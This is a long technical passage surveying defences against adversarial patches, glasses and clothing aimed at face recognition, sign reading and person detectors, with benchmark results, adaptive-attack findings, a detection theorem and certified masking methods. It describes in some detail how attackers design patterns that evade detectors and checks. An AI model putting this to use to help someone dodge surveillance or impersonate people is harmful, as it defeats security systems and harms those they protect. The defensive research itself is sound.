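The last term is the entropy that remains in $A$ once $B$ is known. Suppose a window of leaves has 6 bits of entropy, and knowing the window next to it reduces this to 4, so their mutual information is 2 bits. If a patch also has 6 bits but its neighbour reduces this only to 5.7, the mutual information is 0.3 bits, and the patch stands out. The software averages each window's mutual information with its neighbours above, below, left and right, and repeats this across the image to make a heat map.

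A second heat map marks areas whose image quality differs from the rest, which the software reveals by compressing the picture again. This clue is probably weaker for a printed patch, because the camera captures and compresses the patch and the scene together. The software combines both maps and uses Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, to find the exact edges of the suspicious region.

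The patch-agnostic defence doesn't use the recognition model and needs no examples of patches. However, it could mistake a logo on a shirt for a patch, because a logo also has little in common with the fabric around it. The method is also slow. In one test it took about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres. *PatchBlock* (2026) proposes a lighter patch defence for small embedded devices.

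### Networks trained to find patches

Developers can also train a separate neural network to detect patches, using pictures that contain known ones. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) describes several such systems. One of them, Segment and Complete (SAC), uses a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. A second step completes the shape in case the network missed part of it, and the software then removes the region.

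NAPGuard trains an object detector with a single category, "patch". According to Byrd Victorica and colleagues, the training emphasises the fine, high-contrast detail typical of adversarial patterns, and a filter suppresses natural features while the detector runs. For faces, *RADAP* (2023) aims to defend against many kinds of patch.

NutNet learns from clean pictures instead. Its autoencoder compresses and rebuilds small blocks of an image, and works well on blocks like those it was trained on. If a rebuilt block differs too much from the original, NutNet treats that block as part of a patch. SAC, NAPGuard and NutNet check images without using the recognition model, but their performance depends on how closely their training pictures resemble the images they later check.

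### Comparison with a stored photo

A door system, unlike a road camera, usually has a stored photo or template of each enrolled person. If it keeps photos, it can compare a new image with the photo of the employee the model has named, one area of the face at a time. An intruder's adversarial glasses may give her a high score for the whole face, but her mouth, chin and cheeks still differ from the employee's. A high overall score with low scores for the uncovered areas would be grounds for an alarm. If the real employee wore new glasses, the area around the eyes would differ but the rest of the face would match.

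This comparison needs a way to tell faces apart using only parts of them, and a recognition model is the obvious tool. The software can cover the glasses in both pictures before running the model, so that their pattern cannot affect the result. A beard, a medical mask or several years of ageing can also make an honest user look different.

The approach does not help much against dodging. If the model fails to identify someone, the system has no way to choose which photo to use. It could search all the photos with the covered area left out, but this amounts to running face recognition again on less of the face.

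### Repainting the image

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step, and some versions can fill in a missing part of a picture from what surrounds it. DIFFender uses one to locate a patch and restore the area. Ma and colleagues take a different approach with their own defence, DISPATCH, which repaints the entire image before deciding where the patch was:

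1. The software lays a grid of 32 by 32 squares over the image, coloured like a chessboard.
2. The diffusion model repaints all the white squares, using the black ones as context. In a separate run, it repaints the black squares from the white ones.
3. The software combines the repainted squares into a complete new image and measures how much the colour of each pixel has changed.
4. It smooths these differences and sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little.
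5. It replaces the pixels that changed a lot with their repainted versions and keeps the others from the original.

This works because the diffusion model was trained on ordinary pictures. It tends to reproduce a coat or a wall fairly closely, but to replace an adversarial pattern with something more ordinary. DISPATCH doesn't use the recognition model, but its diffusion model was trained on the same pictures as the object detectors it was protecting, which probably helped.

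Average precision (AP) is a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects in a set of pictures and reports fewer that aren't there. Three kinds of patch that hide people reduced the average AP of three detectors from 93.9 to 68.6. DISPATCH raised it to 89.3, compared with 87.2 for the patch-agnostic defence, 83.4 for Jedi, 81.2 for NutNet and 70.1 for SAC.

The team also attached a printed 12-inch-square patch to a person. Indoors, the patch hid the person from one detector in 99% of frames without a defence and in 20% with DISPATCH. Outdoors in shadow, DISPATCH reduced the rate from 100% to 26%. The method takes about 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, and the team recommends it mainly for work that can wait, such as analysing surveillance video after an event.

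Step 4 always produces two groups, even if the image contains no patch, so DISPATCH repaints part of every image. This did little harm to the detection of people, whom a detector can recognise from their general shape. It could do more harm to the reading of a sign, where a small change to one digit alters its meaning.

### Rejecting, masking or repainting

As Ma and colleagues point out, a check that only rejects images cannot help the system get the right answer. Repairing the image can help only if enough of the object remains visible. A camera records nothing behind an opaque sticker, so any symbol the repair puts there is a guess based on the rest of the picture.

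The table compares the likely effects of the three responses.

| Response | Sticker at the edge of a stop sign | Sticker over the first digit of an 80 km/h sign | Adversarial glasses at a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the image | The car gets no reading, although most of the sign is visible | The car gets no reading | The door stays shut until the wearer removes the glasses |
| Mask the region | The model can probably use the shape, colour and letters | The model has only the "0" and may choose any limit ending in it | The model has to identify the wearer from the rest of her face |
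| Repaint the region | The model sees an almost normal stop sign | The software may paint a 3, a 5 or an 8 | The software invents eyes that may belong to nobody |

The middle column is dangerous because a repainted digit can look normal, so the model may report the wrong limit with high confidence. A masked digit leaves a visible gap that another part of the system could treat as missing information. A safer system would repaint or mask the sign only when the sticker lies outside the symbol. Otherwise, it would treat the limit as unknown and look for it in earlier frames or on a map.

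Masking can also create a false object. Ma and colleagues found this in attacks meant to make a detector report something that isn't there. The patch-agnostic defence sometimes located the patch correctly and replaced it with black pixels, but the detector then reported the black shape as an object. Repainting avoided this in their examples.

For a face recognition system that controls a door, rejecting the image is still better than reconstructing the hidden part of the face, because the reconstruction doesn't help verify the person's identity.

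### A common test of patch defences

Developers usually choose the patches and models they test their defences on, which makes the published rates hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors to make 94 types of patch, and added each type to images of people from two public collections. The resulting dataset, APDE, has 94,000 images.

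The patches in the main comparison hide people from the detector. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector but designed the patches without considering any defence. Some of the defences are much easier to defeat when the attacker knows about them. The table covers the nine defences without a mathematical guarantee. With no defence, the average AP for detecting people was 30.74.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average AP | Lowest AP |
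|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Blocks that an autoencoder rebuilds badly | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| Patch-agnostic defence | Mutual information and image quality | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | Sharp edges | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | Trained patch detector | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | Trained network that marks patch pixels | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | Entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 |
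| Z-Mask | Unusually strong activity inside the recognition model | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The top three are within 0.6 points of one another on average, so their order means little. NutNet has a clearer advantage in its worst case, and it is also one of the fastest. LGS, a simple formula from 2018, did better than several much more complicated methods. However, Jedi scored higher than NutNet in tests by Ma and colleagues, who used fewer attacks and detectors. All these results concern patches on people's bodies, and the order could be different for faces or road signs.

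Finding the patch accurately was not enough to restore the detector's performance. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches' true positions best, but NutNet's masks, which were only average in this respect, gave the lowest attack success rate. This is probably because covering part of a patch can disable it, whereas covering too much of the person makes them harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by how well the detector finds the attacked object.

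Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of patch with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. The attacks became weaker with distance, and the defences did worst when the camera viewed the patch nearly head-on. Methods that had done well on digital images generally did well here too, but the patch-agnostic defence fell behind several others. It often found the patch but also mistook people for patches and removed them. The same defence also had limited success in printed-patch tests by Ma and colleagues, where the patch still hid people from one detector in about 40% of frames indoors and in outdoor light.

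### Patches that look natural

Most of the defences had trouble with patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. GNAP, one method of making such patches, reduced AP only to 73.48, and NAPGuard raised it to 81.26. Against T-SEA, which makes more obviously artificial patches, NAPGuard raised AP from 36.57 to 79.21. The gain was smaller for GNAP partly because it is a weaker attack and left less damage to repair. But NAPGuard also failed to find most of the GNAP patches. Its masks had a 10.59% overlap with the true patches for GNAP, compared with 77.18% for T-SEA. SAC's overlap for GNAP was almost zero.

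Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches were hard to detect because they contain less fine, high-contrast detail. Zheng and colleagues measured this detail and found little difference between natural and artificial patches. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a neural network extracts from them. The artificial patches were close to one another, and the natural ones were further away. This suggests that a defence trained on typical patches fails on natural ones because they are unlike its training examples, so training on a wider range of patches should help.

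Retraining SAC, NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO on part of APDE produced an average gain of 15.09 points across the defences. NAPGuard's AP against GNAP rose from 78.96 to 85.42, and SAC's rose from 70.03 to 76.86.

### Patches absent from the training data

An attacker can also design a kind of patch that didn't exist when the developers trained the detector. To measure how much this matters, Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, added ten different patches to pictures from two public collections. A neural network converted each picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier used the list to decide whether the picture contained a patch.

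When the classifier had trained on the same patch in other pictures, the best combination was 99.3% accurate on one collection and 99% on the other. When the team trained it on one patch and tested it on the remaining nine, the best average accuracy fell to 79.9% and 76.9%. Average accuracy on the first collection ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch. The classifier that had done best on familiar patches was among those that lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who tests only on familiar patches may well choose the wrong system.

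Training on a single patch is an unusually severe test. Zheng and colleagues trained defences on many types of patch, then tested them against two clothing attacks that were not in the training data. The broader training helped some defences much more than others. Against one of the attacks, it raised SAC's AP from 4.17 to 71.29, but Ad-YOLO's only from 18.29 to 22.36.

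## Do these checks hold against an attacker who knows about them?

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from tests in which the designer of the patch or glasses did not account for the check. Adversarial glasses are designed by a computer search for a pattern that fools the recognition model, and an attacker who knows about the check can have the search look for a pattern that also passes it.

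Testing a check on old attacks is a poor guide to how it will hold against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 patterns that fool a door's recognition model, and the check flags 990 of them. The 99% detection rate applies to an attacker who picks a pattern at random from that collection, but a real attacker can search for a single pattern that fools the model and passes the check. The ten that got through show that such patterns exist. Even if the check had flagged all 1,000, the result would be weak evidence, because nobody had designed any of them to pass it. A useful test has to include an adaptive attack, in which the tester searches as hard as a real attacker would for a pattern that fools the model and passes the check.

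### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used digital images to test ten checks that other teams had proposed over the previous year or so. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a check, one who knows its type and how the developers trained it, and one who has a complete copy of it.

Six of the ten checks did much worse than their developers had reported, even against the attacker who was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. All ten failed against the attacker with a complete copy. Five added no protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes to the image, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

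One of the ten, designed by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, is a small neural network that examines the recognition model's inner layers. It detected 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack it detected 81%, with false alarms on 28% of ordinary images, and an attacker who had a copy of it could evade it every time. The attacker's changes to the image had to be about a third larger, but people still couldn't see them. Keeping the details of the check secret helped little. When Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of it on separate halves of the data, attacks designed against one copy evaded the other 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were allowed to be another 28% larger.

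Another check relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial pictures of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border, where ordinary digits have almost no ink and the known attacks had left faint marks. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The difference disappeared in small colour photos. The check had worked because of how the digit dataset was assembled, not because of what makes an image adversarial.

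The most resistant of the ten checks ran the recognition model many times with random parts switched off, and rejected images on which the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then reformulated the attacker's aim and succeeded 98% of the time. On colour photos the changes had to be about five times as large as without the check, but they remained invisible. A developer who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly robust check, so how much a failed adaptive attack shows depends on how much effort went into it.

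These attackers could alter every pixel of the image. An attacker wearing printed glasses has far less freedom, so a check might work better against her.

### A check trained on adversarial glasses

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, tested this possibility two years after their first printed glasses. They attached Metzen's design to recognition models built on VGG, a well-known face recognition network. The check works on numbers the recognition model calculates partway through its processing, not on the photo itself, so it depends on what the model has extracted from the face by then.

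The team trained the check on 20 photos of each of 170 people, together with an adversarial version of every photo. In a standard detector test on 20 people who were not in the training data, it flagged every adversarial image and accepted every ordinary one.

The adaptive attack used a neural network that generates glasses resembling real frames found online, with fooling the check added to its training objective. The team tested it against two recognition models, one covering ten people and the other 143, using three photos of each attacker. An impersonation counted as successful only if the model was more than 92% confident that the attacker was the chosen victim, and a dodge only if the model gave the attacker's true identity a probability below 1%. In tests that included the check, it also had to rate the image as more likely ordinary than adversarial.

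| Recognition model | Aim of the attack | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Dodging | 100% | 100% |
| 10 people | Impersonation | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Dodging | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Impersonation | 88% | 90% |

The check made no measurable difference. The rise from 88% to 90% is well within the margin of error.

These tests were digital, with the glasses pasted onto photos. Sharif and colleagues also tested printed glasses on people in front of a camera, and the wearers dodged recognition in 96.5% of frames on average, but the check was not running. Printed glasses might therefore pass the check less often than digital ones. Some of the printed impersonations failed because the designs needed extreme colours that didn't survive printing, and a pattern that must also fool the check might have this problem more often. Still,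 the check's perfect score on 20 new people did not indicate how badly it would do against an attacker who knew about it.

Having to fool the check did not change the attack's success rate, but it made the glasses somewhat easier for people to recognise as algorithm-made. In an online study, 353 people saw flat pictures of glasses, all the same shape, and marked each pair as a real design or one made by an algorithm. They marked real designs as real 60% of the time, digital attack glasses 51% of the time, and attack glasses that also had to fool the check 42% of the time.

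### A theorem about detection

The failures so far are of particular checks, and a better check might succeed. In 2022 the computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved that detecting attacks with any such check is, in one sense, nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

Take a recognition model together with its check, and call the pair robust at distance $d$ on a genuine image $x$ if two things hold:

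- The pair accepts $x$ itself and gives the right answer.
- For every altered image within distance $d$ of $x$, the pair either rejects it or still gives the right answer.

The theorem states that anyone who has such a pair can build a classifier that never rejects anything and gives the right answer on every image within distance $d/2$ of $x$. The proof is short:

1. The new classifier receives an image $z$, which may be an attacked version of $x$. It searches all the images within $d/2$ of $z$ for one that the pair accepts, and gives the pair's answer for that image.
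2. If the attacker moved $x$ by at most $d/2$, then $x$ lies within the area of the search. The pair accepts $x$, so the search always finds something.
3. The search may find some other image $w$ first. But $w$ is within $d/2$ of $z$, and $z$ is within $d/2$ of $x$, so

$$\text{dist}(x,w) \le \text{dist}(x,z) + \text{dist}(z,w) \le \frac{d}{2}+\frac{d}{2} = d$$

4. The pair gives the right answer on every image within $d$ of $x$ that it accepts. Its answer on $w$ is therefore right.

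The classifier in the theorem may be too slow to use. If an image has 10,000 pixel values and each can change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, the search covers $9^{10{,}000}$ images. The theorem therefore neither proves that a good check is impossible nor provides a practical classifier.

This result is mainly useful for judging claims. Suppose a developer claims that, on 90% of images, a check stops every attacker who knows about it and changes pixels by up to eight brightness levels. If that is true, a classifier exists that gets 90% of images right under any change of up to four levels. Researchers have spent years trying to build classifiers that resist such changes, with limited success. It is possible that a simple check implies a much better classifier, but it is more likely that the developer's adaptive attack was too weak.

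The theorem has to be adapted for glasses and stickers, because a patch changes a few pixels a lot. If the attacker can change only a known area, such as the front of the frames, the same proof works without the halving. A check that stopped every pattern on the frames would imply a classifier that recognises people whatever their frames look like. Such a classifier is plausible, because a model could cover the frames and use the rest of the face. If the patch can be anywhere, the altered image and the one found by the search may differ from the original in two separate places. The recognition model and its check must then together withstand two patches to yield a classifier that withstands one, so a claim that they withstand a single patch implies less.

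The theorem is not evidence against a check that has extra information, such as from a depth camera, because the classifier built from that check would have the same information and might be robust for that reason. It also doesn't limit how well a check can work against attackers who don't know about it.

### Adaptive attacks on patch defences

Zheng and colleagues assumed unaware attackers in the main comparison of their common test of patch defences, but they also ran adaptive attacks. Most of the defences became much less effective. SAC, which trains a network to mark the pixels of a patch, was easy to defeat. The patch-agnostic defence, which looks for regions that don't match their neighbours, held up best.

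They attribute the patch-agnostic defence's resistance to its large outlining model, which makes it hard for an attacker to work out which changes to the pattern would help. They also found DIFFender harder to attack than NutNet because its diffusion model behaves randomly. But these properties obstruct only one way of searching for an effective pattern. The 2017 check was also randomised, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it once they changed their approach.

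Jedi and Z-Mask should be harder to evade than LGS. Jedi looks for areas with many different shades, and Z-Mask looks for unusually strong activity inside the recognition model. According to Zheng and colleagues, a patch needs these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them to avoid detection also weakens the patch. LGS looks for sharp edges, which only some patches need, so an attacker can get past it with a smoother pattern.

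This argument depends on the patch being small, because a pattern that covers a whole body may not need to be as dense or strong at any one point.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested how the size of a square patch held in front of the body affects FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the model. With a patch of the usual size, FNC kept average precision (AP) above 53 even when the attacker knew about it, compared with 37.3 without FNC. When the patch's sides were one and a half times as long, FNC gave no benefit against a patch designed to defeat it, but AP stayed above 60 against a patch of the same size designed without FNC in mind. In these tests, FNC failed only when the patch was both larger and designed to defeat it.

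Few people could carry a board that big without attracting attention, so the team printed patterns on cloth and had it made into shirts and trousers. They designed one set of clothes against an undefended version of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. They designed another set against three versions at once: the undefended one, one with FNC, and one with adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images.

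Two men wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, meaning that the model failed to locate the wearer with at least 50% confidence.

| Defence | What it acts on | Clothes designed against the undefended model | Clothes designed against three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| LGS | Input image | 28.12% | 82.81% |
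| IDBD | Input image | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| SAC | Input image | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Jedi | Input image | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | Input image | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame around the image | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| FNC | Signals inside the model | 95.31% | 98.44% |
| APE | Signals inside the model | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| Adversarial training | The model itself | 5.47% | 64.84% |

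Five of the nine defences (LGS, IDBD, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard) are input-side checks that look for a suspicious region and repair it. IDBD searches for both varied shades and sharp edges. UDF also changes the image before the model receives it, but without testing for anything.

The clothes in the last column were not designed to beat any of the five input-side checks. They got past them anyway, because a pattern that fools several versions of a model tends to fool others too. SAC and NAPGuard made no difference to the success rate of any clothes the team tested. Both were trained on examples of confined patches, and a patterned outfit has no patch-shaped boundary to find. Clothes designed specifically against LGS or IDBD might have done even better, so the figures for these checks are not a worst case.

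The test involved only two people, of similar age and height. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 128, so the team probably used about 128 frames, many of them nearly alike, and the differences between neighbouring rows may not mean much. From the front, the clothes succeeded in more than 80% of frames whatever the defence, but they did worse from the side, where the camera captures less of the pattern. LGS did noticeably better once the wearer was more than six metres away. A security camera that films people from several angles would therefore have some chances to detect the wearer that this average doesn't show.

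Good results in digital tests may not carry over to real clothes. Jedi gave the best protection of the nine defences against the clothes in the last column when the images were computer-rendered, but it came fifth when the clothes were real.

### Size and natural appearance

A larger pattern gives the attacker more pixels to work with and makes the image harder to repair. Zheng and colleagues found that defences located large patches more accurately than small ones, but the model then did worse at finding the person. Masking a large patch also removes much of the person. If the pattern covered all of a person's clothes, even a perfect mask would leave only the head, hands and shoes visible.

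Natural-looking patches were harder to detect in the test by Zheng and colleagues, but they were also weaker attacks. Clothes reduce this disadvantage because they give the attacker the whole body to work on, so the attacker can accept limits on colour and still hide almost completely. The clothes in the table were not meant to look natural, and their designers left out the step that would have given them a camouflage pattern. Other clothes from the same research group do use camouflage colours. In rendered images with no defence, those clothes reduced AP to 0.32, whereas a square patch free to use any pattern reduced it only to 36.99.

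A person wearing camouflage trousers is also unlikely to alarm a guard. Adversarial clothes can therefore evade both software that looks for confined patches and people who look for something odd.

### Spectral decomposition with adversarial training

The same group has since proposed a defence against both patches and clothes. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines an input-side check, called ASD, with an adversarially trained model.

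ASD measures contrast at several scales. It converts the image to grey, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block is $a, b$ and the bottom row is $c, d$, it calculates three differences:

$$\tfrac12(b+d-a-c), \qquad \tfrac12(c+d-a-b), \qquad \tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

Three differences measure a block's contrast from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonal. The block's strength is the square root of the sum of their squares. A block of bold stripes with rows of 0.2 and 0.8 has a difference of 0.6 from top to bottom and 0 in the other two directions, so its strength is 0.6. A block from a plain shirt, with 0.50 and 0.53 above 0.51 and 0.52, has a strength of about 0.02.

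The check averages each block's strength with those of neighbouring blocks and flags any block whose average is above 0.17. It repeats this on two successively coarser versions of the image, then blurs whatever it has flagged. At the coarser scales it could blur away a small, distant person, so the software runs the person detector on four versions of the image and merges the results. One version is unblurred, and the other three blur the areas flagged at the first scale, the first two scales and all three scales.

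An attacker who knows all this would try a pattern with low contrast. Adversarial training is meant to stop this by making the model resistant to small changes in brightness. To support combining the check with adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, the strength at level $i$ is at most $2^i\epsilon$. This shows that small changes always produce low contrast, but they conclude the converse, that a pattern too weak for the check to find must also be a small change to the pixels. That doesn't follow, because a large change can also produce low contrast, as when one plain shirt replaces another of a very different shade. Experiments would have to determine whether such a change could hide anyone.

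The team tried three adaptive attacks on the defence with a square patch. One targeted the check and the model together, one also penalised contrast, and one restricted the patch to a narrow range of brightness. Against ASD alone, the brightness-restricted attack was the most effective, reducing AP to 58.78. With adversarial training added, the same attack left AP at 92.71, and the most effective of the three reduced it only to 88. Each part of the defence seems to compensate for weaknesses in the other, at least against these attacks.

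The next table gives AP for four kinds of attack in digital tests, in each case with an attacker who knew about the defence.

| Attack | No defence | ASD alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 36.99 | 58.78 | 55.46 | 88.00 |
| Larger patch on a T-shirt | 8.93 | 60.16 | 9.59 | 62.04 |
| Clothes with a repeated pattern | 0.21 | 15.86 | 29.08 | 70.08 |
| Camouflage clothes | 0.32 | 4.71 | 39.59 | 54.64 |

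The average for both parts together is 68.69. The best earlier defence, with the same adversarial training and also under adaptive attack, averaged 46.96. This is real progress, and AP on ordinary images was about 96 with or without the defence. The camouflage clothes were the hardest to resist, as expected for a check that looks for contrast. On another detector, YOLOv8, the lead over LGS with adversarial training was less than five points, and LGS did better against camouflage.

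In the physical world, the combination scored 100 on recorded videos of people in adversarial clothes. This is a much weaker test than the one in the table, because the clothes came from earlier studies that designed them against a detector with no defence and did not try to pass ASD or fool an adversarially trained model. Adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100 on the same videos, so adding ASD could barely improve the results. ASD alone scored 85.94 on the patterned clothes and 18.95 on the camouflage.

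The attacker's knowledge made a large difference in the group's own clothes study. Clothes designed against an undefended detector fooled an adversarially trained one in 5.47% of frames, while clothes designed against the trained detector fooled it in 76.56%. Digital attacks are usually harder to resist than physical ones because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, printing and lighting weaken a pattern. But Jedi's results show that a defence can also be less effective in physical conditions. Nobody has yet reported a test of ASD against real clothes designed to defeat it, and the adaptive attacks in the table come from the people who built the defence.

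Like DISPATCH, ASD is better suited to detecting people than to reading signs, because the highest-contrast areas of a speed-limit sign are its digits.

### When a check only makes attacks larger or more visible

Several of these checks failed to stop an attacker who knew about them but made the attack harder. How much this helps the defender depends on how far the attacker can change the input before people notice. The changes in Carlini and Wagner's digital attacks could grow fivefold and remain invisible, so the added difficulty did not help the defender. A physical attack is already visible, and each further demand on the pattern tends to make it look stranger. In the user study by Sharif and colleagues, participants judged glasses designed to help one wearer dodge recognition to be real designs 56% of the time, but only 40% of the time when one design had to work for many wearers. Requiring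 the glasses to fool the check as well had a similar effect.

Forcing attackers to use more conspicuous patterns helps only if somebody is watching. The drop from 51% to 42% is modest, and the participants knew that some of the designs were artificial. A guard glancing at a queue has no such warning, and colourful glasses are common. At an unattended door, or beside a road at night, a more conspicuous pattern has no downside for the attacker. A larger pattern can even help her, as it did with the clothes. A check that pushes attackers from a small patch to a full outfit therefore makes the attack harder to repair, unless somebody stops people in loud clothing.

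A limit on size is more useful when the operator can enforce it. Sharif and colleagues reported their findings to the US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport checkpoints, and suggested that travellers remove glasses, hats and possibly jewellery before face recognition. This rule removes the pattern without having to detect it, so knowing about the rule doesn't help an attacker get her glasses through. It requires staff or a reliable way to check that people have complied, and it doesn't stop make-up or a realistic partial mask.

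## Can a check for patches come with a guarantee?

When an adaptive attack fails, the developer learns only that one search found no working pattern. A better search may succeed, as it did against the randomised check that Carlini and Wagner tested. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that covers every pattern an attacker could put in the patch, even if she knows exactly how the defence works. The proof applies to one image at a time, and only to patches up to a stated size.

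This guarantee can take two forms. Certified recovery means the system gives the right answer for the image whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is. Certified detection means an attacker may be able to change the answer, but doing so will set off an alarm. If a car approaches a stop sign with a sticker on it, recovery ensures that the car still reads "stop", while detection may only alert it that something is wrong.

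### Masks that cover any allowed patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a recovery defence that works with any image classifier. The defence blanks out one part of the image after another, without trying to find the patch, and runs the classifier on each masked version. When a mask hides the whole patch, the attacker can't influence its answer for that version, because the masked image is the same as it would have been without the patch.

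Trying every position would take too long, since a mask of 24 by 24 pixels fits into an image of 224 by 224 in about 40,000 places. PatchCleanser therefore uses a few larger masks that overlap. If the mask moves in steps of $s$ pixels and the largest allowed patch is $p$ pixels wide, the mask needs a width of

$$m = p + s - 1$$

For a patch 32 pixels wide and steps of 33 pixels, the mask is 64 pixels wide. Six positions across and six down span the whole image, for a total of 36 masks. At least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The patch takes up 2% of the image and each mask about 8%.

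### Two rounds of masking

Suppose a sticker makes the model read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. PatchCleanser proceeds as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks separately and collects 36 answers. If they all agree, it returns that answer and stops, which is what usually happens with an unaltered image.
2. Here they disagree. The masks that cover the sticker give "stop", and most of the others give "45". The software records "45" as the majority answer and examines every mask that gave a different one.
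3. It leaves one of these masks in place and adds each of the 36 masks on top. If the answer never changes, the system returns it. A mask that covers the sticker gives "stop" every time, so the system returns "stop".
4. Another mask might hide half the sticker and give "yield". One of the added masks will hide the whole sticker and change the answer to "stop", so the software discards "yield".
5. If no minority answer survives this test, the system returns the majority answer.

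### Why the pairs prove the result

To certify an image, a tester takes a clean copy with a known label and runs the model on it under every pair of masks. There are $36 \times 35 / 2 = 630$ pairs of different masks. Adding the 36 single masks gives 666 predictions. If the model gets all of them right, no allowed patch can make the system return a wrong answer. It could do so in only three ways, and the proof excludes each of them:

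- All 36 answers in the first round agree on a wrong label. This can't happen, because one mask covers the patch and leaves a masked clean image, which the model gets right.
- A wrong minority answer survives the second round. One of the added masks covers the patch and leaves a clean image under two masks. The model gets that right too, so the answers disagree and the software discards the wrong one.
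- The system falls back on a wrong majority answer. In that case, the mask that covers the patch gave the right answer in the minority. That answer stays the same under every second mask, so the system would already have returned it.

The pattern on the patch plays no part in this argument, so there is no need to test adaptive attacks within the size limit.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the model gets all the masked versions right. On ImageNet, a collection of general photos in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same model without the defence. On a ten-class subset whose classes are easier to tell apart, certified accuracy was 96.4%. Larger patches need larger masks, and certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels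 wide and 20.5% for one that covered a quarter of the image.

With 36 masks, the defence took about 0.67 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. The number of mask pairs to certify grows with the square of the number of masks. *CertMask* (2025) presents a method whose certification work grows only in proportion to the number of masks.

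### Raising an alarm instead

Certified detection needs only single masks. Minority Reports, a method from 2020, raises an alarm when the answers under different masks disagree. Suppose the model recognises a clean image correctly under each of the 36 masks. If an attacker adds a patch that changes the answer for the whole image, the model still answers correctly under the mask that covers the patch, so the two answers differ and the alarm sounds.

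This condition is easier to meet than PatchCleanser's, but the guarantee is weaker because an attacker can set off the alarm whenever she likes. Xiang and colleagues point out that this is a problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

Ordinary images also cause alarms when a mask hides something important. PatchGuard++ (2021) reduces these false alarms by ignoring a differing answer unless the model's confidence in it is above a threshold $\tau$. An image is then certified only if the model gives the right answer with confidence above $\tau$ under every mask, so fewer images are certified.

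HiCert, from Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, makes the opposite trade-off. It is meant for images that the model already misclassifies under some masks, such as a 50 km/h sign that it classifies as 100 when certain areas are hidden. An attacker who puts a patch in one of those areas may be able to make the model classify every masked version as 100. A check that only looks for disagreement between those classifications then misses the attack.

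HiCert also raises an alarm when any masked answer has a confidence below $\tau$. It certifies an image if

$$\max\{\,c(x_M) : f(x_M)\neq y\,\} < \tau$$

where $x_M$ is the clean image under mask $M$, $f(x_M)$ is the model's answer, $c(x_M)$ is its confidence and $y$ is the right answer. In words, the model may be wrong under some masks, but it must be unsure whenever it is wrong. Suppose the model reads the masked 50 sign as "100" with a confidence of 0.6, and $\tau$ is 0.8. The attacker can't raise the 0.6, because the mask hides her patch. Either that answer differs from the one for the whole image, or it agrees with too little confidence, and both cause an alarm.

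The table gives results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. "Plain agreement" raises an alarm whenever any masked answer differs from the answer for the whole image. The false alarm rate is the share of correctly recognised ordinary images that cause an alarm. The last column gives the share of all test images that are recognised correctly, have a certificate and don't cause a false alarm.

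| Method | Certified accuracy | False alarm rate | Certified without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, $\tau$ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 61.4% |
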